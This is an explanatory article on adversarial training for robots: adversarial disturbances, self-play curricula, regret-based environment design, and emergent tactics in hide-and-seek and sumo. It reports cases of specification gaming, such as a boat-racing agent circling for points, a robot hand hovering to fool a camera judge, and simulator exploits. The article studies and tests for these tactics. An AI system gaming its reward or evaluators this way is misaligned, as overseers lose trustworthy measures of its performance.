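Many machines have no opponent, but a second learner can still help to train their policies by controlling the difficulty of the task. It can push the machine during training or design the course that the machine has to complete. This can help prepare a walking robot for shoves, slippery floors and loads that its simulator didn't include, or a warehouse robot for layouts that its developers didn't think of.

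### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a controller, the *protagonist*, together with an *adversary* that applies forces to the protagonist's body. They reasoned that an error in the simulator acts like an extra force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the feet experience an additional force against the direction of motion. A controller that withstands the worst forces an adversary can find should therefore withstand many modelling errors that nobody listed in advance.

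If μ is the protagonist's policy and ν the adversary's, the objective is:

max over μ of ( min over ν of R(μ, ν) ), where R(μ, ν) = E[ r(0) + r(1) + … + r(T − 1) ]

The inner minimum is the lowest score that any adversary can force on a given protagonist. The outer maximum selects the protagonist for which this lowest score is highest. The adversary's reward is −r, so the game is zero-sum, and the designer limits how hard the adversary can push. Training alternates between the two networks:

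1. Freeze the adversary and train the protagonist for a fixed number of updates.
2. Freeze the protagonist and train the adversary for a fixed number of updates.
3. Return to step 1.

If the adversary were permanently frozen, the protagonist could specialise in countering its particular disturbances. Pinto and colleagues used a predecessor of PPO for both learners, and *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same training loop with PPO.

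The max-min objective comes from *H-infinity control*, a branch of control engineering that designs for the worst disturbance. Let w(t) be the disturbance at step t and y(t) the error that the designer wants to keep small, such as the tilt of a pole. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, give the worst-case gain g as:

g² = the largest possible value of (sum of |y(t)|²) / (sum of |w(t)|²)

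If g² is 4, disturbances whose squares add up to 1 can never cause squared errors that add up to more than 4. The designer looks for the controller with the smallest g. For any target value of g, this is a game in which the controller tries to minimise, and the disturbance to maximise:

(sum of |y(t)|²) − g² × (sum of |w(t)|²)

A controller that starts from rest meets the target if no disturbance can make this quantity positive. The second term penalizes the disturbance for its size, whereas the adversary of Pinto and colleagues can push up to its limit without penalty. Engineers can solve the game exactly for small linear systems and prove the bound. Training two neural networks provides no such proof, but it works on bodies with many joints.

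Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated bodies, with 50 training runs for each. Balancing a pole on a cart was too easy to show a difference. On the other four tasks, policies trained against an adversary scored higher on average than those trained without one, even in tests without disturbances. The gap was smaller between the best policies from each method, where the adversarially trained one scored 7 to 8% higher on two tasks and about 1% lower on the other two. Adversarially trained policies also kept more of their reward when the researchers changed the body's mass or the friction of the floor. The researchers didn't test the method on a physical robot.

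### Results from real robots

In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues used an adversary to train a walking policy for TopA, a two-legged robot 70 centimetres tall. A linkage in each leg makes the knee motor turn the ankle as well, an effect most training simulations leave out. The policy first trained alone for 1,000 updates. Then, in each of five cycles, the adversary trained for 200 updates against the frozen policy, and the policy trained for 200 against the frozen adversary. The adversary could push the robot's feet, alter its speed commands and falsify its measurement of which way is down.

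| Test | Simplified leg model | Accurate leg model | Accurate leg model and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time before a fall under a constant push, in simulation (10 seconds at most) | 4.77 s | 8.48 s | 9.71 s |
| Successful runs out of 100 with the most erratic speed commands, in simulation | – | 12 | 73 |
| Indoor course of about 100 metres, real robot | Not completed | About 6 min | 3.1 min |

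All three policies had also trained with random pushes, so the last column shows what a learned adversary adds to random disturbances. On the real robot, the policy trained against an adversary averaged about 0.54 metres per second and the one trained without an adversary about 0.28, so the attacks hadn't slowed it down. The adversarially trained policy also ran for 40 minutes at public demonstrations without human intervention.

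The accurate leg model mattered more than the adversary, because the robot couldn't finish the course without the model. Maslennikov and colleagues report only one time per policy and don't say how many attempts there were. The adversarial policy had 2,000 updates in total, and if the other two stopped at 1,000, part of its advantage could come from longer training.

Adversarial training data also helped a robot that handles objects. In a test from *HyperSim* (2026), a person abruptly disturbed the target object while the robot was working. Policies whose training data included adversarial trajectories succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 25% for a policy trained without them.

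### How hard the adversary should push

The limit on the adversary's strength can change which behaviour training favours. Suppose a robot can walk fast, walk cautiously or stand still. Walking fast earns 10 points but loses 3 for each unit of push. Walking cautiously earns 6 and loses 1 per unit. Standing still always earns 0. The adversary may push with any strength up to a limit b, and since a push can only lower the score, it always uses all of b:

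| Limit b | Fast: 10 − 3b | Cautious: 6 − b | Stand still | Best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | Fast |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 0 | Fast |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Fast or cautious |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Cautious |
| 7 | −11 | −1 | 0 | Stand still |

The choice changes at b = 2, where 10 − 3b equals 6 − b. Above b = 6, even cautious walking has a negative worst case, so the robot never takes a step.

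With a limit of 3, the robot walks cautiously even when nothing pushes it, and earns 6 points instead of the 10 it could have earned. This is *over-caution*, a loss of ordinary performance because the policy trained for worse conditions than it meets. With domain randomization, if the pushes varied evenly between 0 and 3, the average push would be 1.5, and walking fast would earn 5.5 points on average against 4.5 for walking cautiously. The policy would therefore keep walking fast, with a worst-case score of 1. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a score of 1 means, for example, a slow walk or a broken robot.

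Whether caution helps a real robot can depend on the surface it walks on. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) trained policies with different levels of risk aversion, without an adversary, and tested them on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. On a ramp, the most cautious policy took shorter steps and failed to climb 30% of the time. On grass, which it hadn't encountered in training, it had the highest success rate, while an ordinary PPO policy collected reward faster but coped badly with disturbances. The researchers therefore added an algorithm that tries several policies as the robot walks and favours those that do best.

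A safety filter can also be too cautious. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), an adversary disturbed a simulated Go2 as it tried to cross a map. Without a filter, the robot stayed safe in only 16% of runs. One filter kept it from making meaningful progress, while another kept it safe and walking in all 50 trials.

A robot that can estimate the disturbance doesn't always have to assume the worst. In the example with a limit of 3, a robot that could measure the push would walk fast when it was below 2 units and cautiously when it was above. It would earn 10 points on calm days and still have a worst case of 3 points. *ADAPT* (2026) gives a humanoid's policy such an estimate. The policy did better than one without the estimate at a force of 40 newtons, which was within the training range, and at 60 newtons, which was beyond it. The researchers also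 tested the real robot with weights of up to 4 kilograms on one hand, again more than in training.

### Unstable training and impossible tasks

Like a rival that always wins, an adversary that is too strong can stop the protagonist from learning. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a simulated one-legged hopper. The adversary twisted the hopper's joints, at first with 10% of the hopper's own strength and after 300 updates with 100%. At full strength, the adversary made the task unsolvable, and the hopper's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training.

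Starting with a weak adversary, or training the policy alone first, helps only if the final limit leaves the task solvable. Other methods give the adversary a reason to hold back. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game* made an early attempt in 2022, with an adversary whose restraint adapts during training. Lee and Lee instead have the adversary maximise a ratio:

(total cost to the controller) / (total squared size of the disturbance)

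Both totals are discounted. Doubling every push makes the denominator four times as large, so it raises the ratio only if the controller's cost more than quadruples. But a pendulum that starts off balance has some cost even without a push, so the unmodified ratio grows without limit as the pushes shrink to zero. Lee and Lee add 1 to the estimates that scale each term in their training formula. This has roughly the effect of adding 1 to both the cost and the disturbance, which keeps the ratio finite.

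In simulations of a double pendulum, their controller had the lowest cost of the methods compared at every level of force, including one beyond the training limit. It also had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of altered masses, although the adversary had only applied forces. The advantage was smaller on a single pendulum, which is easier to balance. Lee and Lee point out that their ratio doesn't provide a formal H-infinity guarantee, because it measures the cost against one learned adversary, not the worst possible disturbance.

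Another way to restrain the adversary is to limit how often it attacks. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, let an adversary alter both the observations and the actions of a Unitree G1 humanoid. They argue that if the attacks never stop, the policy learns to recognise them and moves defensively all the time without fixing its actual weaknesses. Their adversary therefore pays a price λ for every time step in which it attacks:

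adversary's objective = E[ total reward for attacks ] − λ × (number of attacked steps)

An attack is then worthwhile only if it is expected to add more than λ to the attack reward. This encourages the adversary to wait until the robot is vulnerable, such as during an awkward landing. The researchers report that after this training, the real robot crossed difficult terrain and followed long, agile sequences of movements.

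### Asymmetric self-play

One way to ensure a task is possible is to have a policy do it first. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two policies, Alice and Bob, which take turns controlling the same body. Alice acts for a while, then stops. In the *repeat* version, the simulator returns to the starting state and Bob has to reach the state where Alice stopped. In the *undo* version, Bob starts where Alice stopped and has to return to the starting state.

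If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob t_B, their rewards are:

Bob's reward = −k × t_B

Alice's reward = k × max(0, t_B − t_A)

The constant k only sets the scale. If Bob runs out of time, t_B counts as all the steps that Alice left over. Suppose the two share 80 steps. If Alice sets a task in 5 steps and Bob fails, Alice earns (75 − 5)k, or 70k. If Alice takes 20 steps and Bob fails, Alice earns only (60 − 20)k, or 40k. Alice earns nothing if Bob completes the task as quickly as Alice did. Alice therefore does best by choosing the shortest task that Bob can't yet do, and has to find a new one once Bob has learned it.

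In the repeat version, the task is always possible for Bob if the physics is predictable, because Alice has just done it from the same start with the same body. The undo version also requires Alice's actions to be reversible. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat version for a car in a valley, because rolling down a slope is much easier than driving back up. The repeat version is simple to run in a simulator, but on a physical machine a person or another controller has to restore the starting state before Bob's turn.

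In a small, predictable world with a finite number of states, Bob would do every task as fast as possible if he and Alice were at an equilibrium. If he were slower than necessary on one task, Alice could earn points by setting that task and doing it by the quickest route, which an equilibrium rules out. The argument assumes a separate table entry for each combination of state and goal, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

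In the simulated valley, a policy that trained only on driving out never succeeded. With asymmetric self-play, the policy learned about as well as with two leading exploration methods. But the tasks Alice sets may not resemble the machine's intended task. In a maze with a light switch, when the light was usually on at the start of practice, the undo version worked well and the repeat version worked poorly, because only undoing gave Bob much practice at switching the light on. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) explains that developers can also penalise Alice for setting undesirable goals. Bob can then learn from a recording of Alice's movements even if he fails.

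### Designing environments by regret

Alice can only set goals within an existing world. An environment designer can change the world itself, for example by choosing where the walls of a maze go. If the designer simply earned points whenever the learner failed, it would wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues reward it for the learner's *regret* instead, which is the gap between the best achievable score and the learner's score. If U(θ, π) is the expected score of policy π in environment θ, and π\* is the best policy for that environment:

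Regret(θ, π) = U(θ, π\*) − U(θ, π)

Regret can't be negative, because no policy scores higher than the best one. Now suppose that reward comes only from reaching the goal and the maze has no route to it. Every policy scores 0, including the best, so the regret is 0 − 0 = 0. An impossible maze therefore has the lowest regret there is:

| Maze | Best achievable score | Learner's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
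| Easy | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Difficult but possible | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer that maximises regret picks the difficult maze rather than the impossible one, which a designer that minimises the learner's score would pick.

This derivation assumes that all failures have the same score. If a drone loses 2 points for crashing and none for hovering, crashing on an impossible course gives a regret of 2, because hovering would have been better. Dennis and colleagues prove that a policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret still succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some policy can do so. The result holds if scores vary among failures, and among successes, by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure.

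Regret also counts the points a robot loses by being cautious. In the walking example with pushes of up to 3 units, the fast robot's largest regret is 2, when the push is 3 and it earns 1 point instead of 3. The cautious robot's largest regret is 4, when there is no push and it earns 6 points instead of 10. Minimising the largest regret therefore favours the fast walk, and the choice switches to the cautious walk only at b = 4, not at b = 2.

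Nobody knows the best achievable score in a newly built maze. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second learner, the *antagonist*, in a method called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design):

1. The designer builds an environment.
2. The protagonist, which is the policy that the developers want to train, and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's highest score minus the protagonist's average score.
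4. The designer and the antagonist train to increase this number, and the protagonist trains to reduce it.

If quick solutions earn more reward, the antagonist scores highest on easy mazes. The designer then does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so the difficulty rises only as the protagonist improves.

Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists on human-designed mazes that they had not seen in training. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED policies reached the goal in 40% of trials. Policies whose designer was trained only to make them fail reached it in 10%, and those trained in random mazes never did. In a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%, respectively. On the one-legged hopper, PAIRED kept the task solvable even with disturbances at full strength, and the resulting policy performed better under changes in mass and applied force.

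### How the estimate of regret can fail

The antagonist may be too weak to give a good estimate of regret. If a maze has a solution that neither learner has found, both score 0, so the estimated regret is 0 although the true regret is large. The designer then earns no more reward for this maze than for an impossible one, so the protagonist may never practise a skill it needs.

Luck can also make the estimated regret too high. Suppose a random gust decides whether a drone can get through a gate, so that every policy succeeds half the time and the true regret is 0. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0 and each learner makes four attempts, the antagonist has a 15/16 chance of succeeding at least once, so its expected best score is about 0.94. The protagonist's expected average is 0.5. The estimated regret is therefore about 0.44 on average, and the designer is rewarded for a gate at which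 no policy can do better than chance.

The proof that PAIRED leads to a policy with the smallest worst-case regret also assumes that all three learners are at an equilibrium and that the antagonist and the designer together have found their best response, but training doesn't guarantee either condition.

Some later methods don't use an antagonist. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) trained agents for simple video games inside a *world model*, a network that had learned from recordings to predict what happens next. It chooses starting points for practice by averaging the critic's positive errors, which occur when things go better than the critic predicted. This needs only one learner, but chance can also distort the score. If the critic correctly predicts a 50% chance of success at the windy gate, half the attempts produce an error of +0.5, and more practice doesn't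 reduce it. The agents did well on new game levels, but a robot trained this way would also depend on how accurately the world model predicts physics.

Developers may not need to estimate regret if they can state what makes a task possible. In *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025), for example, a four-legged robot runs across stepping stones, and the generator places each new stone so that the previous two remain feasible.

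### Choosing a rival, a disturbance or a designer

The choice depends mainly on what the developer can't predict about the machine's working conditions:

| Main uncertainty | Second learner | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| What other agents with their own goals will do | Rival | Tactics that work only against familiar opponents |
| Forces, loads, wear or sensor errors | Disturbance | Over-caution, or an adversary too strong to learn from |
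| Layouts, terrain or goals | Environment designer | Impossible tasks, and solvable ones that the designer never sets |

Training against a rival suits racing or pursuit. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues tested their pursuit policies in 42 real flights, against both learned opponents and conventional controllers. A robot that only has to stay upright in a crowd may not need a rival, since most people who bump into it aren't trying to knock it over. An adversary that pushes the robot is closer to the problem, and its force should be limited to the strongest shove the robot has to survive. The adversary also has to be able to cause the faults that matter, and one that can only push won't reproduce a delayed command or a failed sensor.

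Environment designers have less support from physical tests, as both Dennis and colleagues and Sukhbaatar and colleagues worked entirely in simulation. Dennis and colleagues note that a designer may be unnecessary if the developer has an accurate model of the working conditions or can list all the important cases. For a robot that always works in the same hall, measuring the hall and varying the uncertain quantities at random may be enough. A delivery robot that crosses unfamiliar streets, carries different loads and passes cyclists faces all three kinds of uncertainty. Its developers could add second learners one at a time, keeping each only if the robot then does better in tests with conditions that none of the learners produced.

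## Why unforeseen tactics appear, and how to sort them

A policy that trains against another learner often develops tactics that its developers neither described nor rewarded. Some of these would work on a real machine, but others depend on an error in the simulator, a gap in the reward or the habits of a single opponent. Developers have to tell the two kinds apart before the policy controls a physical machine. The classic example of unforeseen tactics is OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek.

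### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) sets one to three hiders against one to three seekers in an area with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. The players are simple round bodies that can apply a horizontal force to themselves, turn, grab a nearby object and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each player observes whatever is in front of it and in its line of sight, and has 30 distance sensors all around it.

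An episode lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders earn 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers' reward is the reverse. Players who stray too far outside the play area lose 10 points. No part of the reward depends on boxes or ramps.

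All the players shared one policy network, which learned by self-play with PPO. The tactics appeared in this order:

| Stage | New tactic | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock the boxes in place | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
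| 4 | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter ("box surfing") | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected stage 4 to be the last, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But box surfing appeared after another 270 million episodes, more than twice as many as all the earlier stages took together. OpenAI's announcement describes six strategies, "some of which we did not know our environment supported".

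In a comparison of batch sizes, the standard setup, with 64,000 short sequences of play per batch, needed 132.3 million episodes (31.7 billion time steps) and 34 hours to reach stage 4. At that speed, 380 million episodes would take about four days. Batches of 32,000 also worked, but with 16,000 or 8,000 the training never converged. The critic normally received the full state of the game. When the researchers limited it to what the players could observe, training got no further than stage 3 on the same computing budget.

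Varied surroundings also helped more stages appear. With random walls, all six stages appeared even with one player per side and a fixed set of seven boxes. Without walls, four stages appeared when team sizes varied and only two when each side had one player. In some of these simpler games, the hiders ran away, carrying a box as a shield.

To find out what general skills the players had learned, Baker and colleagues retrained the network on five new tasks. They compared it with an untrained network and one trained alone with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

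| Task | Result after hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Lock a hidden box and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Lock four boxes in an order the player has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved behind walls | Slightly worse than the network that had practised alone |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as the untrained network, but slightly slower to learn |

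The last result is striking because these players had already built shelters in millions of episodes. On the two building tasks, a network from stage 1, before the players used any tools, did about as well as networks from later stages. Memory did improve, and the stage 6 network scored 20% higher than the stage 1 network at locking a box and returning. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills are too entangled with each other to reuse. They also reset the final layer of each network before the tests, so the players had to relearn part of how they chose actions. Even so, a robot that learns to barricade a door in one game may not have learned a general building skill.

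### Four causes

An outcome-based reward does not specify how to achieve the outcome. The hiders earn points for being out of sight, however they manage it. Unforeseen tactics also appear without an opponent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour. In one, a program played a boat-racing game for points, which it earned by hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race. Its average score was 20% above that of human players. When there is an opponent, the tactics that work also depend on what the opponent does.

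A second cause is that each new tactic changes the value of everything the other side can do. Leibo and colleagues define a challenge in exactly this way, as a change in a policy's value relative to the alternatives. In hide-and-seek, seekers who keep a hider in view for n of the 144 scored steps earn 2n − 144 points. Suppose that finding a hider in the open takes 24 steps, that fetching a ramp takes 50, and that a seeker with a ramp can enter a shelter at once:

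| Seekers' choice | Hiders in the open | Hiders in a locked shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Search at once | +96 | −144 |
| Fetch a ramp first | −4 | +44 |

The seekers lose 100 points by fetching a ramp while the hiders are in the open, so training discourages it. Once the hiders build shelters, fetching one gains them 188 points, even though the ramp and the reward function are the same.

A lone learner in an unchanging world has only one column in this table, so of the four causes, only this one requires a second learner or a designer who keeps changing the task. Baker and colleagues tried to produce the same interest in objects by rewarding players for reaching rarely visited states. Players moved the boxes a good deal when the researchers counted only box positions, but substantially less when the count covered everything a player could observe. The researchers therefore had to decide in advance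 which kinds of novelty to reward, whereas in hide-and-seek the competition gave players a reason to move the boxes.

The third cause is the number of attempts. Box surfing requires a seeker to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, and push towards the shelter while holding the box. If a seeker did each of these independently by chance in 1% of episodes, it would do all four in one episode out of 100 million. If earlier stages had already taught it to do each of the first two in half of episodes, it would do all four once in 40,000 episodes, which is 2,500 times as often. A single agent also benefits from more attempts, but playing against an opponent teaches the intermediate skills and creates situations, such as a row of locked ramps, that a lone player would hardly ever encounter.

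Finally, agents can exploit errors in the simulator. Baker and colleagues found that hiders removed ramps by pushing them through the outer wall at a particular angle. According to Packt Hub, a technology news site, seekers also learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Agents trained alone exploit such errors too. Dharna and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program practised the shooting game Doom inside a neural network that predicted the next moment of play. The program learned to move so that the predicted monsters never fired, which doesn't work in the real game.

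An opponent makes these errors more useful to exploit. When the hiders had locked away the ramps, ordinary tactics stopped working for the seekers, and an unphysical move was the best one left. The errors can also affect the other side's policy. The hiders in stage 6 spend preparation time locking boxes against an attack that real seekers on foot or on wheels couldn't make. Removing box surfing from the seekers' policy would still leave this pointless defence in the hiders' policy.

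### Simulated wrestlers

Two years earlier, *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) reported unforeseen tactics in bodies that had to balance. These included a four-legged "ant" with 8 motorised joints and a humanoid with 17. In the sumo game, a player wins 1,000 points by knocking the other over or pushing it out of a ring, and the loser loses 1,000. Both players lose 1,000 in a draw, so waiting is as bad as losing.

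Random movements almost never win such a game. The players therefore began with a dense reward for skills such as standing. This reward faded to zero over the first 10 to 15% of training, after which only the result of the game earned reward. The humanoids developed a stable fighting stance and learned to knock each other over with their heads. In another run, one wrestler charged and the other stepped aside at the edge of the ring. In a game where one humanoid tried to run past another, the blocker learned to raise a hand and the runner learned to duck under it. In a penalty shoot-out, the kicker moved quickly left and right near the ball to mislead the defender.

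None of these movements was rewarded directly. When Bansal and colleagues kept the dense reward throughout training, the wrestlers only stood up and moved to the centre of the ring, and they lost to wrestlers trained mainly on match results. Tactics also varied between runs that differed only in random seed, so a developer who watches one run will miss some of the tactics the same setup can produce.

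Some of the skill learned in sumo carried over to standing in wind. A sumo humanoid that had never encountered wind stayed up for an average of 372 steps in the weakest wind tested and 123 in the strongest, compared with 179 and 95 for a humanoid trained only to walk. The comparison favours the sumo humanoid, because its game involved standing firm, while the walker had learned to move forward.

### Four kinds of tactic and their tests

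Tactics fall into four kinds, depending on what they need in order to work:

| Kind | Example | Test | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit of the simulator | Pushing a ramp through a wall | Change the physics engine and the action rules | The tactic fails while ordinary skills still work |
| Loophole in the reward or rules | Circling for points in a boat race | Audit the reward against the purpose | The reward rises but the purpose isn't met |
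| Exploit of one opponent's weakness | A trick that only a training partner falls for | Swap the opponent | The tactic fails against strangers |
| Sound tactic | Blocking a doorway with boxes | Replay on hardware at low energy | The tactic still works |

The hardware test comes last because it is the most expensive and because an undetected exploit could damage the machine.

A tactic that relies on one physics engine's errors should fail in another, because engines differ in how they calculate contact and friction. Ordinary skills will also suffer, because the policy has adapted to the first engine in many small ways, so the developer needs to compare the two declines. If a robot's walking succeeds 90% of the time in the old engine and 80% in the new one, while a tactic drops from 90% to 5%, the tactic probably depends on the engine. An easier first check is to keep the engine and halve its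 time step, which makes the contact calculations finer. The developer should separately vary the rules that turn the policy's commands into forces, since these are also part of the simulator.

**Auditing the reward.** The developer chooses a measure of the task's purpose that is not part of the reward, then looks for episodes with a high reward but a low score on this measure. For the boat race, the number of completed races would have exposed the problem immediately. The measure has to be hard to satisfy without achieving the purpose. In another case that Dharna and colleagues describe, people judged from a single camera whether a robot hand was holding an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was holding the object.

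Contests between learners have their own loopholes. In PAIRED, a method by Dennis and colleagues, an adversary designs the environment and earns reward when the antagonist outscores the protagonist. Dharna and colleagues report that in an early attempt on a simulated robot, the adversary pushed the protagonist much harder than it pushed the antagonist. It had apparently found a way to tell them apart, though the researchers never established how. The gap between their scores therefore no longer measured what the protagonist had yet to learn. Applying the same recorded forces to both learners would have revealed the problem.

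An audit also depends on the purpose the developer writes down. In a variant of hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues asked the hiders to protect food from the seekers and expected them to build a large fort around it. The hiders instead pushed the seekers, who couldn't yet move, into a corner and walled them in with boxes. This tactic is sound if the purpose is to protect food, but if the purpose is to study how agents build forts, or if the seekers stand for people, it exploits the rule that keeps the seekers still at first, which nobody had thought through.

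**Swapping the opponent.** The developer tries the tactic against opponents from separate training runs and counts how often the tactic succeeds, since the overall win rate also reflects other skills. A large drop means the tactic relied on the familiar opponent, as with Singh's agents, which were competitive against each other but lost to a random player. Bansal and colleagues saw the same overfitting in long runs and reduced it by training three policies in one pool. Humanoid wrestlers from the pool clearly beat those trained without one, but the pool made little difference for the ants, perhaps because they behaved much the same in every run.

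**Replaying on hardware.** A 30-kilogram robot moving at 1 metre per second carries 15 joules of kinetic energy (½mv²), and at a quarter of that speed it carries less than 1 joule. Slow replays suit tactics based on position or leverage, such as blocking a door. They can't confirm a tactic that needs speed, such as a charge or a sharp turn in flight. The developer has to build up to such tactics in stages, with padding or a tether.

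A single successful replay isn't conclusive either. Dharna and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm that had to produce a steady electrical oscillation on a physical circuit board without the usual components. It scored almost perfectly by turning the board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The tactic worked on hardware, but only in that room. Trying a tactic on a second machine in a different place is a much better test than repeating it on the first.

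Some tactics belong to more than one kind. Knocking an opponent over with one's head is physically possible and works on many opponents, but a simulated head doesn't break. Changing the physics engine won't reveal this problem if neither engine models damage. The audit will, because the reward includes no penalty for the impact. Whoever runs the audit must also decide whether to accept the tactic of the drone that forced its rival into a gate frame, since that manoeuvre has already worked on real aircraft.

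### Box surfing, test by test

Baker and colleagues explain box surfing by the way their players move. The movement action applies a force to the player whether or not it is touching the floor. Let m be the player's mass, M the mass of the box, F the force, μ the coefficient of friction between box and floor, g the acceleration due to gravity and a the resulting acceleration. While the player stands on the box and holds it, the two move as one body:

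(m + M)a = F − μ(m + M)g

The box slides whenever F is greater than μ(m + M)g. A real robot on legs or wheels would have to get F by pushing against the box. The box would push back with the same force in the opposite direction, and the two forces would cancel. A person on top of a box can shift it slightly by jerking their weight, but can't propel it steadily.

The study doesn't report any of the four tests for box surfing, but the rules of the game allow a prediction for each:

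1. *Change the physics engine.* With the same action rule, the tactic would probably survive, because any engine that obeys Newton's laws moves a body when an outside force acts on it. The engine calculates correctly from a force that shouldn't exist. A developer who stopped here would wrongly clear the tactic. The next step is to change the action rule, for example by allowing the force only when the player touches the floor, or by applying an equal and opposite force to whatever it stands on. In either case the box should stop moving.
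2. *Audit the reward.* The seekers' purpose is to see the hiders, and surfing achieves that. The reward and the purpose agree, so this isn't a reward loophole.
3. *Swap the opponent.* Surfing should work against hiders from any training run who leave a suitable box unlocked, and fail against those who lock them all. It therefore doesn't depend on one opponent's peculiarities. Even hiders who know the defence can't always carry it out, because teams of one or two often run out of time to lock every box.
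4. *Replay on hardware.* A slow, wheeled robot that grips the box beneath it should stay where it is.

Box surfing is therefore an exploit of the simulator that comes from the action rule, so a better physics engine wouldn't fix it. Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator, although the original team, whom they quote, also attributes it to the way the players move. The same tactic might be sound for a strong enough drone. A drone pushes against the air, so it can apply a force to itself without touching the floor, and a strong one could grip a box and drag it across a room.

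### What "emergent" means

Researchers call tactics like these emergent, but they disagree about how much the word implies. Some think the learners invent the tactics. Bansal and colleagues write that competition can produce behaviours "far more complex than the environment itself". Dharna and colleagues argue that learning from reward can create new knowledge. They cite a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line, although players learn to use this type of move only on the third or fourth. Go players first suspected an operator's mistake but later adopted the idea.

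On the other view, the learners search among possibilities that the designers built in. Hide-and-seek is good evidence for this, because the designers supplied the ramps, the boxes and the ability to lock them, and fewer stages appeared when they removed the walls. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the space of strategies is "inherently bounded" and expect no more than six stages in the current game.

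Part of the disagreement is about whether to count the rules or the games they allow. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a strong player's behaviour is certainly more complex than that page. But the rules also define every possible game. In this sense every tactic is built in, even AlphaGo's famous move, so being built in doesn't mean a tactic is trivial to find.

Open-endedness is a stronger claim because it requires new tactics to keep appearing. Hide-and-seek doesn't support it, since the sequence of new tactics ended, and the weak results on the building tasks suggest that the players hadn't learned widely useful skills. The evidence is consistent with a search through a set of possible tactics that was limited but too large for the designers to list. Engineers can use this by taking away an action, such as pushing while off the floor, which removes every tactic that needs it, including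 those nobody has thought of.

In *AgentGarten* (2026), a pretrained AI model played a version of hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker. The model received camera-like images, controlled the players by writing short programs, and kept notes between rounds of five games. Hiders built shelters by the fourth round (at most 20 games), and seekers used ramps by the tenth (at most 50 games). In the 2019 study, these tactics took about 25 million and 100 million episodes. The researchers warn against treating the ratio as a measure of efficiency, because their model already knew about objects and tools, while the 2019 players started from random networks. The model's training data may even have included descriptions of the 2019 study. The result suggests that general knowledge can supply the ideas of shelters and ramps, and that much of the 2019 training went into discovering them from scratch.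 Box surfing isn't among the behaviours the researchers highlight, and general knowledge would be unlikely to suggest it.

### Noticing a new tactic during training

The reward curve is a poor way to detect new tactics. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered the defence against box surfing. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the players locked. Shelter building was clear in these measurements, but box surfing caused only a slight rise in box movement, which would be easy to overlook without the recordings.

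Theory may eventually provide a more general signal. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that deep reinforcement learning moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, with plateaus between sudden improvements. The local learning coefficient, a measure of the policy's complexity, should rise at each transition. A developer could use a rise to decide when to inspect the policy, but couldn't tell from it what the policy had learned. In self-play, the developer would have to measure regret against frozen opponents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, adds that a sudden jump in an overall score needn't come from an abrupt change in any one component. A developer looking for a part of the network that suddenly began to produce box surfing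 might find only gradual changes.

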